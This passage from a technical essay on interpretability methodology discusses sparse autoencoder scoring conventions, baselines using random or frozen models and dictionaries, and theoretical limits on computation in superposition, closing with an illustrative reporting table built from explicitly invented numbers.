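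SAE training needs a convention about scale because it could otherwise reduce a penalty on activation size by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. One solution is to fix the length of each decoder vector. For its transcoder, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* instead multiplies each activation by the length of the corresponding decoder vector before applying the penalty. Either convention makes scores comparable within a dictionary, but not between dictionaries that use different conventions.

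Cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale and requires no data, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. Two connections can have the same cosine similarity even if one changes a logit by 5 and the other by 0.001.

Effectiveness measures the size of an effect in nats, a unit that has a meaning outside the feature dictionary, so Turner and colleagues can compare a connection that ends at a feature with one that ends at a logit. Rescaling the features doesn't change effectiveness. But measuring it requires text, so using this natural unit makes the score depend on the input distribution again.

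### Scoring every pair

Scores for pairs of features become unmanageable in large dictionaries. With ten million features, a single attention head has 10⁷ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁴ scores. Storing them at two bytes each would take 200 terabytes.

Calculating the scores is much easier than checking them. If each score is a dot product of two vectors with 128 entries, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second could calculate them all in about half a minute and keep only the largest. Testing every pair by ablation, at one second each, would take about three million years. Even if only one pair in a million passed the cut-off by chance, there would be 100 million false connections.

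Sampling is useful for estimating totals. Turner and colleagues' random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, for example, is large enough to estimate the share with positive helpfulness to within about one percentage point. But describing what a particular feature does requires a list of the important connections, which a sample can't provide.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned computation should distinguish it from a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on three randomised versions of it:

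- In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original matrix.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding.
- The third was the model as it was before any training.

They also ran a control in which the model kept its trained weights but received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so "cat" had a different vector at each occurrence.

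Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored lower.

Descriptions of features from random models can be correct. A random transformer still carries information about which token is at each position, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "retreat", and a language model can describe it correctly. A good fuzzing score is evidence that the description predicts where the feature fires, and a description can do that even if the transformer has learned nothing.

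Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why the features of random models are so easy to describe. Language may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may make their inputs sparser. They found some support for both explanations in toy experiments but leave open which matters more.

A different measure did separate the models. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation. In the trained models, this entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way, because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

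But entropy by itself doesn't measure abstraction. It was consistently high in the control, where the input vectors contained no stable information about tokens. A feature that fires on unrelated words can have the same entropy as one that fires on many expressions of the same idea. Heap and colleagues call entropy a preliminary measure, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

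### Sparsity in the computation

Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a measure that is closer to the idea of a computational feature. They train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and look at how strongly the features of the first affect the features of the second. For an input feature i and an output feature j, the strength is

J_ij = ∂(activation of j) / ∂(activation of i)

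If 32 features are active on each side, there are 1,024 such sensitivities at that position in the text. Training adds a penalty on their size to the usual losses, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. The computation is sparse if most of the sensitivities are close to zero.

Farnik and colleagues found that this computation was sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones. This is better evidence of learned structure than a fuzzing score that a random model can match. But it applies to the pattern of connections as a whole and doesn't establish that each connection is real. The sensitivities also vary with the text and the scaling of the features, so a fair comparison has to use the same convention for both models.

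### Dictionaries with random parts

Another possible baseline keeps the trained model and randomises the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. One variant froze the decoder's random directions and trained only the encoder. Another froze the encoder's random read directions. A third, "soft-frozen" variant let the decoder vectors move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

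The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones overall, but their directions are not entirely random, because the limit leaves plenty of room to learn. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's stream, a random direction r is nearly at right angles to any particular feature direction f. The vector 0.8·r + 0.6·f therefore satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with f.

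The fully frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and on some measures they did clearly worse. For one type of SAE, the reconstruction explained 85% of the variance in the activations with normal training, 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder.

A test of causal editing also favoured the trained SAE. Researchers transfer feature values from one word to another, for example to change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while keeping the language as French. The trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74 at most sparsity levels, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. The trained SAE improved on that baseline by about 0.23, and the frozen decoder by only about 0.1.

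In one setting, training made no visible difference to sparse probing, which predicts a labelled concept from a single feature. The frozen decoder and the trained SAE both reached an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. The researchers suggest that a very large dictionary will contain some features that match a concept by chance. For example, if each of the 73,728 features in these dictionaries had a random 50% chance of firing on each of 15 labelled texts, we would expect about two to match the labels perfectly.

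They also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the correct features. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three found only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, which keeps the k largest entries for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

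When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the fourth type of SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The synthetic features were independent of each other, which real features probably aren't, but the result still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the directions that produced them.

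These baselines don't yet cover scores computed from weights. The researchers didn't test transcoders and don't claim that the same gaps would appear there. Liu and Deng compare flagged features with others in the same trained model, but not with features from a random one. A random model with trained embeddings would be a particularly useful test. Its SAE features would probably respond to single tokens. Because trained embeddings place related tokens close together, many of these features might have coherent lists of read tokens even though the layers were untrained.

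### How many features a network could compute

We can also compare the number of features counted in a network with the number that a network of that size could, in theory, compute. The theoretical results are mostly about networks that calculate many logical functions at once, such as the AND of two inputs.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) constructs a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of m sparse inputs using roughly m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, that formula gives 100 neurons for 499,500 ANDs, although the ignored factors could make the actual number of neurons much larger.

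In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a network can compute a chosen list of m ANDs with about √m · log m neurons, but that its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to m · log m. Their construction chooses the neurons for each AND at random, and is the source of the codes that Adler and colleagues later found in trained networks.

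A lower bound like this comes from a counting argument. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 inputs into eight pairs. A type of network that can compute the ANDs for any of these pairings needs at least that many different settings of its weights, so the weights must be able to store at least 21 bits. For a million inputs in 500,000 pairs, the minimum is about 9.2 million bits, or between 18 and 19 bits per AND. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow slightly faster than the number of ANDs.

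This argument works only because someone has specified the features in advance. The number of bits depends on how many different lists of ANDs the network might have to compute. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and the number of features depends on what we count as one. A network that computes eight ANDs also determines whether the first is true and the second false, along with every other combination of the eight. We can't use the bound to decide whether those combinations are further features or only facts about the original eight.

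Even with a fixed list, capacity is only an upper limit. A network may compute far fewer features, and training may not find the most efficient arrangement. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on formulas made of up to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Errors on the training data began to appear when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. The researchers attribute these errors to a limit on how many codes fit into the weights. But these networks are very small, and bounds that describe growth at large sizes can't predict exactly where a 64-neuron network should fail.

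Their work does include a baseline for weight-based evidence. They counted how often the patterns their theory predicts appear in the weight matrices, and found them much more often than expected by chance. They could do this because they had written the formulas and knew which inputs belonged together.

### What a usable measure would report

To be usable, a measure of computational features would need a stated cut-off, a null model (what the score would be by chance), a unit and a causal test. For query specialists, a report could look like this, with invented numbers:

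| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | In one head, 4% of features give over 95% of their simulated attention to ten keys, and 7% give over 75% |
| Null model | After a random rotation of the decoder vectors, 1% and 3% do |
| Unit | Shares of attention, with every decoder vector scaled to the same length |
| Causal test | Removing a feature lowers attention to its predicted keys by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for equally active features below the cut-off |

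A reader could calculate from the first two rows that about a quarter of the features above the stricter cut-off, and over 40% of those above the looser one, are probably there by chance. Reporting each head separately also keeps the total from growing with the number of heads.

Liu and Deng report results for several cut-offs, but they would need to add the null model and a stricter causal test. The first three rows of the table require no text once the dictionary exists. The causal test requires text, and its result applies to the kind of text the researchers used.
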